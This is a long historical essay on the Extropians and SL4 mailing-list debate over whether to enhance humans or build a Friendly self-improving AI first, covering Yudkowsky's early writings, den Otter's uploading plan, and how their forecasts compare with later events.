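# Enhance Humans First or Build Friendly AI First: The Debate on the Extropians and SL4 Mailing Lists

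## The mailing lists, the institute and the two routes to greater intelligence

From 1999 through the 2000s, members of two internet mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, argued over which kind of smarter-than-human mind should come first. One side wanted to first raise human intelligence by technical means, then let the enhanced humans deal with whatever came next. The other side, whose chief advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to write an artificial intelligence that would improve itself. Nearly everyone involved was a transhumanist, someone who believes technology can and should take people beyond their biological limits. Most expected either route to lead to the Singularity, their word for the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence and what follows from it.

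The human route was called intelligence amplification (IA), which covers drugs, surgery, implants and genetics. Used broadly, the term also included uploading, or whole brain emulation, which means copying or moving a human mind from the brain into a computer. The machine route was to build a "seed AI". Yudkowsky (2000) describes this in *The Plan to Singularity* as an AI that starts out dumber than a human but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence gained from each redesign to make the next, until it passes human ability. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to have benevolent goals and keep them.

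### Extropians, and a guide to brain surgery

The Extropians list opened in 1991. It was named after extropianism, the school of transhumanism that the philosopher Max More had developed. Early members had to pay to join and could not share messages with outsiders, but both rules had lapsed by 1999. *An extropian festival* (2026), published in the online magazine Mindplex, credits the list with starting present-day transhumanist futurism and names More and Yudkowsky among its most influential members.

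In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, told the list about two web pages he had just written, *Staring Into The Singularity* and *Algernon's Law*. The first urged everyone to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The second was a manual for enhancing human beings, which doesn't fit well with the usual picture of him as someone interested only in AI.

Yudkowsky's *Algernon's Law* (1996), named after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, states the law as follows: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Yudkowsky reasons that if one simple mutation could make people much cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have appeared already, and selection would have spread it. We don't see such a mutation, so any simple change with a large benefit must have a drawback that outweighed the benefit for our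 ancestors. But he also says that the brain expanded recently and is still in evolutionary flux, which makes it less obvious that evolution has had time to try all the simple changes. He asserts that the major ones "seem to have already occurred" without arguing for it.

He meant the law as an engineer's warning, like Murphy's Law, and he spends most of the page looking for ways around it. A change that makes a person's genes less likely to spread can still be acceptable to the person. A designer can also make several changes at once that are each harmful alone but whose harms cancel out, a combination that evolution would need eons to produce.

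His main proposal was "Specialization", which means diverting neurons towards one mental ability at the expense of others. A researcher would watch people solve problems, identify the pattern of brain activity that goes with the wanted ability and the emotion that triggers that pattern, then continuously stimulate the seat of that emotion so that the ability takes up more of the brain. The first subjects would be chimpanzees, followed by children who gave their own informed consent. For adults, he proposed finding whatever in the brain produces rationalisation and fitting it with an off switch, or at least an indicator light. He thought this would add as much to intelligence as everything else on the page put together.

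The evidence was thin, and much of it came from Yudkowsky's own case. He believed he was a natural Specialist, strong in causal analysis and weak in short-term planning, and he cited a very high score on a university entrance test at age eleven and a collapse of mental energy a year or two later. He conceded that the test statistics were nearly useless because he had skipped a grade, and that he had put most of the supporting details into words only after he had the theory. The page does show where he started, since even the version he revised in February 1999 describes a Singularity "dependent upon" the people who would re-engineer brains.

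### The thread of July 1999

By then Yudkowsky was quarrelling with the list's chief defender of the human route, a poster who signed as den Otter. Den Otter wanted a spacecraft to carry people to safety when the trouble started, and in March 1999 Yudkowsky told him that no such escape existed: "We're all in this together." In July den Otter called the plan to build a seed AI and hope for its benevolence "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He proposed to develop uploading instead and then upload everyone involved in the project at the same moment.

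On 23 July another member, Paul Hughes, quoted that proposal under the subject line *IA vs. AI* and answered "Exactly!" He wrote that he had been promoting IA over AI all along, and that no other issue had done so much to alienate him from the official extropian and transhumanist movements. Yudkowsky first replied within the hour, forecasting that uploading would come two decades after AI. Den Otter answered the next day, granting that both options were extremely risky but arguing that the Singularity had far more destructive potential. Max More joined in on a separate point. In a remark preserved in Yudkowsky's message of 1 August, More told den Otter that total control was neither desirable nor beneficial, even if he were the one to have it.

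Den Otter had written about uploading, but Hughes agreed with him about IA. The debaters constantly switched between the two, and "IA" itself covered two rather different projects.

Modest enhancement makes a living person somewhat sharper without changing the brain's design. It might involve a drug or the training Yudkowsky describes in the *Plan*, in which people watch their thoughts and emotions on a brain scanner and learn to notice when they are rationalising. He considered the training harmless and practical with the equipment of the day.

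Radical enhancement rebuilds the living brain. It includes his Specialist children, implants that join neurons to silicon, and tiny devices attached to individual neurons to change how they process information.

Uploading moves a mind from the biological brain to a computer. It requires an extremely detailed brain scan and a computer able to run the result, neither of which would come from improving drugs.

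An argument against one of these projects can fail to apply to the other two. A pill might arrive in time even if uploading comes too late to matter, and the safety of a pill is very little evidence that rewiring a person's emotional system is safe. Hughes treated the projects as a single option, but Yudkowsky's guesses in the *Plan* spread them over 25 years. He guessed that adults would be re-engineered for greater rationality in 2015, that brain-computer devices would follow in 2020, that in 2030 people whose brains had been altered in childhood would be making contributions, and that uploading would come in 2040.

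Yudkowsky objected to the confusion. "Let's distinguish 'uploading' from 'IA'," he wrote to den Otter on 1 August, in the same thread. He was "real big on IA", but "I'm not an uploader". When den Otter called for a project to enhance human intelligence with available technology, Yudkowsky, who had written *Algernon's Law*, laughed at being told this and offered such a project his advice, brain scans and genetic material. He wanted to use IA "as a means to AI", because cleverer people would write the program sooner, and he expected that most people with enhanced intelligence would choose to work on AI. The two men differed mainly over what enhanced people should do next and whether AI research should wait for them, as den Otter wanted.

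### *The Plan to Singularity*

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced the *Plan* on Extropians, in a message headed *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, with 2010 as the target date. The document sets out how to get a seed AI built, with human enhancement in a small supporting role.

Yudkowsky argued for pursuing AI before uploading because he thought a smarter-than-human mind had to exist before nanotechnology arrived. He expected nanotechnology, machines that build with individual molecules and can copy themselves, to arrive around 2010 and lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone. He guessed that AI would come in 2020 without extra money and effort, but he thought these could speed it up relatively easily. He called developing uploading before nanotechnology "basically impossible", since the gap was wider and uploading was harder to speed up.

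The *Plan* also has a decision rule, which is to choose the action with the highest expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability given that action. In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity, while for another action the chances are 20% and 45%. The first action therefore raises the chance of a Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of war by ten. If all other outcomes have zero value, it is the better choice only if a Singularity is more than twice as good as a war is bad. Yudkowsky admits that he never did the arithmetic and that rough magnitudes were enough for him.

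He applied the same reasoning to people who preferred uploading. He doubted that it mattered whether a grown-up mind had begun as a baby human or a baby AI. Even if minds of human origin were more likely to be nice, he argued, sabotaging AI would still be a mistake, because a fight between the two camps would lower the chance of either Singularity and raise the chance of war. The argument is sound if the war is as near and as likely as he thought. If the war is distant or avoidable, delay does less harm and the preference for human minds matters much more.

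The fullest discussion of enhancement is in a contingency chapter on what to do if nanotechnology comes first. One fallback there is "emergency neurotranscendence", which means trying every imaginable way of adding power to a human brain, in the hope of producing someone who could write a seed AI or at least rescue humanity. Yudkowsky thought this was unlikely to work, because machines that can work safely inside a body are harder to make than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would probably arrive first.

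### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky already had his own mailing list. His announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), gives the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", but that day was a Thursday. He may have meant 11 April, which was a Sunday. Membership was restricted, and the list was for sharing advice and resources among people working to bring the Singularity about. Its charter excluded futuristic debate and discussion of the Singularity itself.

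SL4 seems to have filled the gap between a list for practical work and the free-for-all on Extropians. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the Timelines wiki, dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), Yudkowsky described SL4 as a moderated "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over repeated discussion of the basics.

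SL4 stands for Shock Level Four, the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to measure how much future a person can accept without shock. Level four is the Singularity. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, people can find their own place on the scale because lower levels seem boring to them and higher ones seem flaky. In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained on Extropians that almost everyone used the levels to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant to measure what no longer shocked them. The name therefore worked as an entry requirement, since the list was for people who could discuss the end of the human era calmly.

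Part of the quarrel took place on Extropians, though people who know it by reputation tend to place all of it on SL4. Hughes opened the *IA vs. AI* thread more than six months before anyone sent a message to SL4, and den Otter, Hughes, More and Yudkowsky sent all their messages in that thread to Extropians.

The institute came out of the same circles. The *Plan* had called for a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" and estimated that it would cost about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 on hand to be sure of lasting three years. It noted that the cause had begun online, that likely board members lived all over the world, and that Yudkowsky was "extremely reluctant" to be the founder. He nevertheless founded the institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines, the mission on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial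 Intelligence". A year earlier, in his argument with den Otter, Yudkowsky had given even odds that a superintelligence would be benevolent. The institute gave one side of the mailing-list dispute a legal organization, which could accept tax-exempt donations from April 2001. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013.

The institute's founding made much of the *Plan* out of date, and Yudkowsky added a note at the top saying so. He now believed that designing a seed AI would take fewer resources than he had thought, so a private team would do it in three stages. The open-source AI industry at the centre of the original strategy might be unnecessary, but that strategy would remain as a fallback if he was wrong. The instructions for setting up an institute were obsolete because it now existed. Yudkowsky still put AI before human enhancement, but he now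 expected to reach AI with a smaller group and less outside help.

SL4 and the institute brought other people into the debate. Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, discussed Friendly AI with Yudkowsky on SL4 in 2000. Yudkowsky reported to Extropians that October that Goertzel expected an AI to grow smarter slowly, inside a human economy. The philosopher Mark Walker argued for the human route, and Wei Dai later did too. Dai had started the everything-list in January 1998 to discuss whether all possible worlds exist. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, he noted that interest in such questions correlated strongly with interest in the Singularity, and that his own interest in the Singularity predated the list.

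### What survives

The record of these discussions is good from 1996 onward but very poor before then. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom, a long-standing member, mentioned on Extropians that nobody had archived the list's early days. Yudkowsky's reply, much of it in capitals, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Early subscribers had also agreed to keep their discussions private, so anyone who found a personal copy could not simply post it online. The public record contains no arguments about enhancement and AI on the list from 1991 to 1995.

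The 1999 thread is much better preserved, but it needs careful reading because members replied by quoting one another line by line. This preserves a lot of text, though often at second or third hand and with pieces missing. The site that held the messages also blocked search engines for years, until Wei Dai put up a mirror. SL4's archive survived better, perhaps because the list started later. When a member proposed closing the nearly silent list in 2011, the archive was still on the list's own website, and at least two copies existed elsewhere.

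Yudkowsky's web pages pose another difficulty because he revised them in place. The *Plan* survives in a version last modified in April 2001, and *Algernon's Law* in the February 1999 revision. In the 1996 message announcing the law, the claim covered "any simple enhancement of the human mind", but by 1999 it covered only "major" ones. When another member asked about the law on Extropians in June 2002, Yudkowsky restated it without "major", but said only that any simple attempted enhancement is "probably" a net evolutionary disadvantage.

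## Would human enhancement arrive in time?

Yudkowsky's main argument against waiting for enhanced humans was that they would arrive too late. He expected a technology that could kill everyone to arrive within about fifteen years, and the more powerful kinds of enhancement to arrive decades after that. He also thought nobody could hold AI back in the meantime. If he was right on all three counts, it hardly matters whether enhanced humans would make better guardians than a machine.

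In the *IA vs. AI* thread, Yudkowsky estimated that nanotechnology would become possible in 2015, smarter-than-human AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, and that the average person would be able to upload in 2060. He marked each date "CRNS", the participants' label for a forecast that assumes the current rate of progress and no Singularity beforehand. He didn't explain in that message how he arrived at the dates, and they later changed. By January 2000, when the *Plan* set its 2010 target, Yudkowsky preferred to finish the AI by 2005, though he thought it equally possible that AI and nanotechnology would both develop more slowly.

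### Den Otter's arithmetic

Yudkowsky took den Otter's plan for simultaneous uploading to mean waiting until 2060, when uploading would be widely available. He argued that den Otter would then have to prevent nanotechnological war for 45 years, from 2015 to 2060. Den Otter would also have to stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40 years, and spend 20 years stopping dictators, or anyone on the list, from uploading themselves early. Yudkowsky said he might believe this was possible once den Otter had ended all war and eliminated drug use.

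Den Otter replied the next day that Yudkowsky had used the wrong end date. He expected the Singularity to follow immediately after the first wave of uploads, so anyone serious about survival had to be in that wave. His wait would therefore end in 2040, and he would need to survive nanotechnology for 25 years and hold back AI for 20, which he called "still very hard, but feasible". He advised anyone who wanted a place in the first wave to get rich.

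The correction is fair, but it makes the plan much less attractive. The 25-year version is for a limited number of people, some of whom "may choose to uplift the rest later". Den Otter also kept promising things that belonged to the longer schedule. He said everyone who joined would get an equal chance to upload, and he suggested a reversible procedure that left the brain intact. Yudkowsky replied on 1 August that den Otter was imagining the technology of 2060, with uploading kiosks at the local supermarket.

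Den Otter had also pointed out a problem with Yudkowsky's schedule. If nanotechnology came in 2015 and AI in 2020, the world had to survive five dangerous years under the AI plan too, and den Otter thought this was ample time to wipe out civilization. Yudkowsky didn't really dispute this. He put his own chance of success at thirty-something percent and said it was dropping. But he thought extra effort might close a five-year gap but never a 25-year one, an argument he repeated in the *Plan*.

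The danger of waiting depended on how likely a war was. Den Otter argued that more than fifty years without a nuclear war set a good precedent. Yudkowsky replied that nuclear peace depended on conditions that nanotechnology would remove. Only two countries had enough nuclear weapons to damage the planet, they had built their arsenals gradually, and bombs don't copy themselves. With nanotechnology, one person in a laboratory could go from a single working unit to a complete arsenal in hours, so too many parties could start a war, and striking first would be a large advantage. This is a decent argument that such weapons would be unusually dangerous if they existed, but not that they were likely to exist in 2015.

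### What nanotechnology would do to the schedule

Den Otter's best objection used one of Yudkowsky's own predictions. Yudkowsky had said that almost everything the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had written about would follow within a year of the first assembler, a machine that builds things molecule by molecule. Den Otter asked why, in that case, there would be a 25-year gap between the first assembler and the first upload. He bet that tools that powerful could make full uploading feasible in 2020, about the same time as Yudkowsky's AI, so speed would be no reason to settle for AI.

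Den Otter had also checked the source of Yudkowsky's 2040 date. Yudkowsky had attributed it to *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, from which he quoted the line "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040". Den Otter couldn't find the quotation. He reported that Merkle had extrapolated conservatively from existing technology and left out nanotechnology. Merkle concluded that technology available in ten to twenty years, with special-purpose hardware and a budget of about a billion dollars, could determine the structure of a human brain.

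Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, conceded the point: "You're right. Interesting." After looking at Merkle's paper again, he decided that it wasn't about uploading. Merkle proposed making a detailed wiring diagram from a series of brain sections over three years, which Yudkowsky thought would give AI researchers a useful hint but wouldn't preserve a mind. He still seemed to recall a 2040 estimate for uploading without nanotechnology, but he couldn't say where he had seen it.

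The estimate that put uploading 25 years too late therefore had no source, but it wasn't necessarily too pessimistic. If a wiring diagram is only a first step, Merkle's ten to twenty years covers only that step, and the rest could easily have taken until 2040 or later.

Yudkowsky also conceded a point about nanotechnology. A CRNS date assumes that progress continues at its current rate, which would no longer be true once there was a working assembler. He introduced a second timescale, "NRNS", which started when nanotechnology arrived, and gave a new schedule.

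| Time after nanotechnology arrives | What Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Self-copying weapons built for attack |
| 6 months | Spaceships |
| 1 year | Shields against accidental "gray goo", machines that copy themselves out of control |
| 2 years | A working lunar colony |
| 4 years | Uploading |
| About 6 years | Uploading kiosks |

If nanotechnology arrived in 2015, this schedule puts the first uploads in 2019, a year before his date for AI. Nanotechnology would presumably have sped up AI as well, but he gave no new date for it. He could no longer say that uploading would come decades after AI if nanotechnology came first. His remaining case rested on the gap of nearly four years between the weapons and the uploads, and on his belief that no shield against military goo would ever exist.

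The same gap ruined den Otter's plan to wait in space, but only narrowly, because the spaceships come three months after the weapons. Nobody could have predicted the order of two inventions that precisely. Yudkowsky also doubted the escape because he expected the US government to confiscate everything if a company such as Zyvex, which was trying to build assemblers, succeeded. He expected this to end in either a dictatorship or a war, though he admitted that he wasn't sure what would happen.

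If nanotechnology did not arrive early, Yudkowsky needed another reason to expect AI before uploads, and he later gave one on SL4. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) complained about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast superhuman AI for 2029 and always argued for building it by modelling every area of the cortex. Yudkowsky thought that a general understanding of intelligence might produce AI earlier, without reverse-engineering the brain. Uploading has no such shortcut, because it must reproduce a particular brain. This is a better argument for AI arriving first than any in the 1999 thread, but it works only if someone can reach that general understanding before neuroscientists can map the brain. *The SIAI Voice* (2004), a newsletter the Singularity Institute sent to SL4, said only that several technologies could lead to smarter minds and that some seemed likely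 to arrive much earlier than others.

### Could anyone hold AI back?

Den Otter's plan required delaying AI, even by his own figures. He told Yudkowsky, with a winking face, that stopping him personally wouldn't be all that hard. More seriously, he argued that AI researchers were influencing the odds they claimed to be reporting, and that enhancement could easily become the most likely route if some of the top names switched sides. Yudkowsky replied that uploading would not come first no matter how many people switched sides. But a CRNS date only holds while people keep working on the same things at the same rate, and Yudkowsky was himself trying to beat one by recruiting more people.

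Yudkowsky objected to deliberate delay partly because it seemed unfair. He thought den Otter was free to try uploading as long as he sped up his own project and left the others alone. Yudkowsky said he followed this rule himself and didn't "lift the smallest finger against" nanotechnology, even though he expected it to blow up the world. Den Otter answered that the race was far too important for good sportsmanship.

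Yudkowsky gave a more practical reply on 5 August. He said he couldn't stop nanotechnology, only the people he had influence over, who were probably the best people to have it. Attacking them, he argued, would invite retaliation against AI researchers, and he doubted that "a deathmatch among transhumanists" would help anyone survive. I think this is a convincing argument against sabotage by a few mailing-list members, but it doesn't address a delay imposed by governments.

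Den Otter had also suggested that Luddites might notice AI and do it serious damage. Yudkowsky thought they would damage enhancement more, because it was harder to hide. People could at least try to run an AI on a network of home computers and conceal it with encryption. Brain surgery required a complete hospital, imaging equipment and a laboratory, and uploading required either nanotechnology or a laboratory too big to hide. A general crackdown would therefore increase AI's lead over enhancement.

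His own *Plan* undermined this five months later. He had given up on running the final program across the internet, mainly because it would have been a tempting target for regulators and protesters. He now meant to rent supercomputers, and his easiest route to the Singularity included vendors who would "either believe or turn a blind eye". A project on a rented supercomputer is hard to hide, and the owner can switch it off. Still, he thought a complete and enforceable American ban was unlikely, and that the open-source project could move to Australia or China if lesser laws became too inconvenient.

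On SL4 the argument turned to regulation. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, who wanted governments to regulate AI, quoted Yudkowsky's challenge, which Yudkowsky said no previous advocate had met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard answered that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation. That is a good reason to look for a rule, but it isn't the specific rule Yudkowsky had asked for.

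Eugene Leitl wanted to delay AI but didn't expect much from enhancement. On Extropians in March 2002, he wrote that AI was inevitable in the long run, but that nobody should try to build a seed AI while large numbers of slow, biological humans still depended on the Earth's ecosystem. In an earlier message, quoted on the list in September 2000, he had dismissed the idea of using cyborgs to guard against runaway AI, arguing that their biological parts would keep them slow and that even nontrivial implants would take too long to develop. The member who quoted him didn't expect human-level AI much sooner, and wouldn't "bet everything on it".

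### Genes, electrodes and the FDA

Other kinds of enhancement might come sooner than uploading. Mark Walker argued for genetic engineering on the Extropians list in November 2001. He said work could start "right after lunch", because the technology existed and only resources and political will were missing. He asked readers to imagine the project pursued with the kind of enthusiasm that had put men on the moon. He also warned against putting "all our posthuman eggs in one basket", since humans might turn out to be unable to create an AI.

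Yudkowsky (2001), in *Intelligence enhancement*, denied that the technology existed. He argued that biologists could make arbitrary changes to DNA only in the sense that programmers could make arbitrary changes to ones and zeroes, and that knowing how to make a change is different from knowing which change to make. Testing would also be slower, because a genetic engineer has to wait for a child to grow up, while a programmer can run a new version at once. Yudkowsky put the testing cycle at 14 years and added that it was illegal.

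On those figures, an experiment begun in late 2001 would have given its first results in late 2015, after his 2010 deadline, and its second in 2029. This timing argument is much stronger than the one about uploading because it depends on how fast children grow, not on a half-remembered estimate. But it doesn't answer Walker's point about the basket. If AI proved impossible or took fifty years, a slow project would be worth having, and a late start would delay its results.

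Yudkowsky's own suggestion avoided the wait by using adults. Surgeons would implant grids of electrodes in two or more people. He wanted to adapt a design from the company Neural Signals so that it could send signals to the brain as well as read them. He hoped that if the grids were locked in sync, the brains would learn to decode each other's signals and communicate. If the pairs weren't smart enough, he would expand to grids of 64 people. The scheme required the neuroscientist William Calvin to be right about how the cortex represents information, and Yudkowsky called it a guess and an "off-chance". He also said it was illegal but not immoral.

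Robert Bradbury proposed another way to avoid the 14 years, which was to add genes for intelligence to embryonic stem cells, grow millions or billions of them and put them into an adult brain. Yudkowsky said there was "no way" this would happen before the Singularity, citing the FDA, the American agency that approves drugs and medical devices. Mike Linksvayer found the idea exciting but thought there had been no real progress in raising intelligence. One Extropians poster was more hopeful, forecasting in April 2002 that gene therapies to raise the IQ of children, and even adults, could be ready within several years. The poster added that smarter engineers would then make computers improve faster, which would also have made AI arrive sooner.

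By the end of 2002 Yudkowsky was writing more about money and law than about dates. On 9 December he wrote that he would like to see research organizations working on human intelligence enhancement, and would gladly give them all the ideas he had collected before he specialized in AI. His conditions were "at least a hundred million dollars per year" to start with and some way to resolve the legal problems with the FDA. He thought humanity wasn't attentive enough for this to happen, and that meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking".

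The message survives as a quotation in a reader's comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The reader gave its date but not its mailing list or thread, so the quotation alone doesn't show that it was posted to either Extropians or SL4.

Yudkowsky's minimum of a hundred million dollars a year was about a thousand times the yearly budget the *Plan* had proposed for the Singularity Institute, but it wasn't extravagant for medicine. Less than two weeks earlier, in a thread on life extension and the FDA, an Extropians member had estimated that approval took seven years and several hundred million dollars. On that basis, Yudkowsky's minimum would have paid for the approval of one or two treatments. AI had the advantage that a few people could begin work on it without anyone's permission.

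The reader who quoted the message wanted to know whether it came before or after late 2002, when Yudkowsky realised that his 1997 AI proposals would have been disastrous if they had worked, and that he had to stop and say he wasn't ready. This change of mind affects the timing argument because the 2020 date was for transhuman AI of any kind, while the plan now required an AI that its makers knew to be safe, which could take much longer. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, replied to the 2008 essay that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. If Legg was right, Friendly AI might come after human enhancement even if the first powerful AI came before it.

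### The dates in late 2026

The nanotechnology forecast was wrong. No one had built a general-purpose assembler by 2015, and no one has since, so the war that was supposed to make waiting impossible never came. Den Otter's shortcut also failed, because he had relied on assemblers to bring uploading forward to 2020. No one has uploaded a human being, and Yudkowsky's original dates of 2040 and 2060 are still in the future.

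Yudkowsky's 2020 date for AI was too early, but it was by far the best of the forecasts whose dates have passed. AI systems now do many kinds of intellectual work better than most people can, and the companies that build them use them to develop their successors. Yudkowsky correctly predicted that AI would come before uploading, although his reason for thinking it was urgent was wrong.

The mistake matters because the expected war didn't happen, which left time for a slower project. If Walker's engineers had started in 2001, their first subjects would now be in their twenties. They might not be any cleverer, though, since nobody in 2001 knew which genes to change. Companies now sell embryo screening for predicted intelligence, but on Yudkowsky's 14-year cycle, choosing an embryo today would produce its first results in about 2040. Brain implants let some paralysed people control computers,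 but this is still far from direct communication between two brains.

Yudkowsky still supports human enhancement and still thinks it is too slow. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, has a page titled *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, and the answer is "No." The page describes augmentation as a technology in its infancy and compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908 to compete with the Model T. The comparison is about keeping up with unrestrained AI, so it doesn't rule out that somewhat cleverer people could help make AI safe given enough time.

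AI itself is now the danger that sets the deadline, so it matters far more whether anyone can hold AI back. Yudkowsky has reversed his position on this. In 1999 he objected to den Otter slowing down other people's technology, but the book calls for an international halt to superintelligence development. A lasting halt would give enhancement the decades he once said it couldn't have.

Some advocates of enhancement are already planning on that scale. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* assumes that some decades are available and aims to create many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average, a level that would occur naturally in about one person in a trillion. It still lists Algernon's law as a constraint. According to *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund,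 one of the few funders with a programme for this work, planned to give between $2 million and $4 million in a grant round for human self-enhancement and empowerment. That is far less than Yudkowsky asked for in 2002.

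## Would an enhanced human be safer than a designed AI?

Apart from timing, enhancing humans first is appealing because people already care about one another. It seems natural to expect that a mind that starts out human will go on caring as it gets smarter, whereas an AI starts with only what its programmers manage to put in. Max More had a more personal reason. Yudkowsky quoted him in the *IA vs. AI* thread on 1 August 1999 as saying that he had no interest in being superseded by something better, because he wanted to become something better himself.

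Den Otter favoured enhancing humans first, but he didn't expect human kindness to survive the process. In the passages Yudkowsky answered on 28 July, den Otter argued that altruism, bonding and honour had evolved because humans are weak and have to cooperate. He thought a superintelligence would have no use for these traits and would soon get rid of them. He wanted to be among the first uploads so that he wouldn't depend on anyone's mercy. Yudkowsky replied that the argument applied equally to uploaded humans, who were so "messy" that they were even less likely to end up resembling their original selves.

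Den Otter argued that everyone else should also prefer uploads to an AI. If the uploads kept their personalities, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the rest probably wouldn't risk a lethal conflict over it. If their personalities changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. He put the chance of survival at better than 10% for everyone and up to 50% for those taking part. Yudkowsky thought the personalities would probably change, and he didn't accept that a damaged human mind was no worse than an AI.

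### Upgrading a brain

Yudkowsky claimed that human minds "are NOT designed to tolerate architectural changes" and so run a far higher risk of destructive insanity than an AI does. This objection applies more to upgrading than to uploading. If the scan is accurate and nobody alters the result, the upload should wake up with the values the person had the day before. The risk comes from changes that evolution never prepared the brain for, such as speeding up one faculty and not another, or letting the upload edit its own emotions.

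In a message from March 1999 (*>H*), Yudkowsky stressed the need to document a mind, especially how its modules connect, so that someone could design new modules even without understanding the old ones. This helps explain why he expected an AI to cope better, since programmers can document an AI as they write it and no such documentation exists for the brain.

This is a good reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't show how much. Yudkowsky had no data on how often altered minds go mad, and his one example of altered motives was himself. He told den Otter that a trivial difference in the levels of his abilities had been enough to make his motivations non-human. Den Otter thought they were very human, since most people want to find a higher purpose in life. One man's account of his own motives can't settle the question, but if Yudkowsky was right about himself, even mild enhancement might change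 what people want.

Den Otter proposed to deal with the risk by first uploading animals of increasing complexity, reasoning that a procedure that worked for an ape would most likely work for a human. That's a sensible way to test the scanner, since researchers could check whether an uploaded ape still recognised its keepers. But Yudkowsky had asked how den Otter would test the upgrading, and researchers couldn't learn from an ape whether a person would keep their moral principles after a thousandfold increase in intelligence.

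Human trials came next. Yudkowsky called the first uploads "suicide volunteers", partly because he expected rough scans that destroyed the brain to be available before perfect ones that left it intact. Den Otter rejected destructive scans because he thought they would produce a copy and leave the original dead. Refusing them made his plan safer for its members, but it also meant waiting while people who accepted them went ahead.

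He wanted the early subjects to be people who didn't grasp the full potential of uploading, and he suggested serious gamers, who might be eager to enter the ultimate game. Presumably he hoped they wouldn't try to seize power. But people chosen for their ignorance can't give informed consent, and they might quickly work out the potential once they were uploaded.

Den Otter's better idea was a reversible procedure that would switch consciousness between the brain and the machine. This would protect a volunteer from a bad scan, but not other people from an upgraded upload who felt fine and chose not to switch back.

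Yudkowsky's broadest objection was that a human can't faithfully become a "Power", the list's word for a superintelligent being, without a Power's help. If so, the first Power can't be a faithfully upgraded human. He said he could be wrong, but didn't think so from looking at the technology. Den Otter answered "Assumptions, assumptions", and he had a point. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to pass human level by redesigning itself, so he needed to explain why a person couldn't do the same. The lack of documentation makes this harder for a person, but Yudkowsky didn't show that it's impossible.

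### Experiments on copies

Den Otter proposed testing upgrades in small steps. An upload would make a copy of itself, run the copy very slowly and try different settings on it. It would then delete the copy or merge with it. If the changes worked, the upload would adopt them, copy its new self and start again. Because the original would think much faster than the copy, it should have time to notice and stop a problem.

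Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed. This is an especially serious problem for den Otter, who believed that a copy of him would not be him. On that view, each deleted test copy is another person with all his memories and presumably his strong wish to live. The copy would remember agreeing to the experiment, but also expecting to be the one who survived. Merging is less objectionable if it preserves the copy's experiences, though nobody would want to merge with a copy that had gone mad.

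Den Otter suggested that free will could perhaps be "surgically removed" from the test copies. That might make them easier to control, but it would ruin the test, because the upload needs to know how it would behave after the upgrade with its will intact.

Running the copy slowly also delays the discovery of problems. If the copy runs at a hundredth of the original's speed and a change leads to madness after ten years of experience, the original would have to wait a thousand years of its own time to find out. Also, the latest version decides at each step whether the next one is acceptable, so a long series of small changes could lead to something the original person would have found horrifying. Den Otter said only that his method would reduce the risks somewhat, which is probably true.

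### Would it still be the same person?

Yudkowsky also argued that an upgrade could succeed and still leave nothing of the person. He wrote that if every superintelligence becomes selfish whatever it was like before, the change is probably so large that den Otter wouldn't recognise the result as himself. He asked whether it would matter that one program had started as den Otter and another as Bill Gates if both ended up in exactly the same state.

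Den Otter replied that he was no longer who he had been at two, five or twelve, and in some ways was the opposite, yet he still considered himself the same person. Dreams and drugs could also change him a great deal for a while. He cared about having an unbroken stream of consciousness. He had no such connection to Gates, so he would get nothing out of Gates's ascension.

This is a respectable account of survival, and Yudkowsky didn't refute it. He answered that den Otter would have to rank logic above that kind of desire if he wanted his mind to grow. But continuity is only useful to den Otter. Everyone else needs to know what the upgraded mind will do, and they can infer very little about that from its continuity with a man who was harmless in 1999 if it has lost his values.

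For them, the question is whether different minds converge on the same goals as they grow. If they do, it makes no difference to the outcome whether a human or an AI starts the process. Otherwise, a decent human could be a better starting point than a badly programmed machine. Yudkowsky himself had mentioned the possibility in March 1999 that "late-term Powers are sensitive to the initial conditions". His argument against den Otter works only if they aren't sensitive in this way, or if upgrading wrecks human values along the way.

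### Simultaneous uploading

Den Otter didn't want to trust a single upload any more than a single AI. He wanted a group of people to upload simultaneously. The group could be six, 600 or 6,000 people, with a security system to stop anyone from "ascending on the sly". He thought the resulting superintelligences might fight for supremacy but would more likely compromise. Yudkowsky said they might also merge, and he put the chance at "Ze-ro" that millions of people could keep their intelligence synchronised while upgrading.

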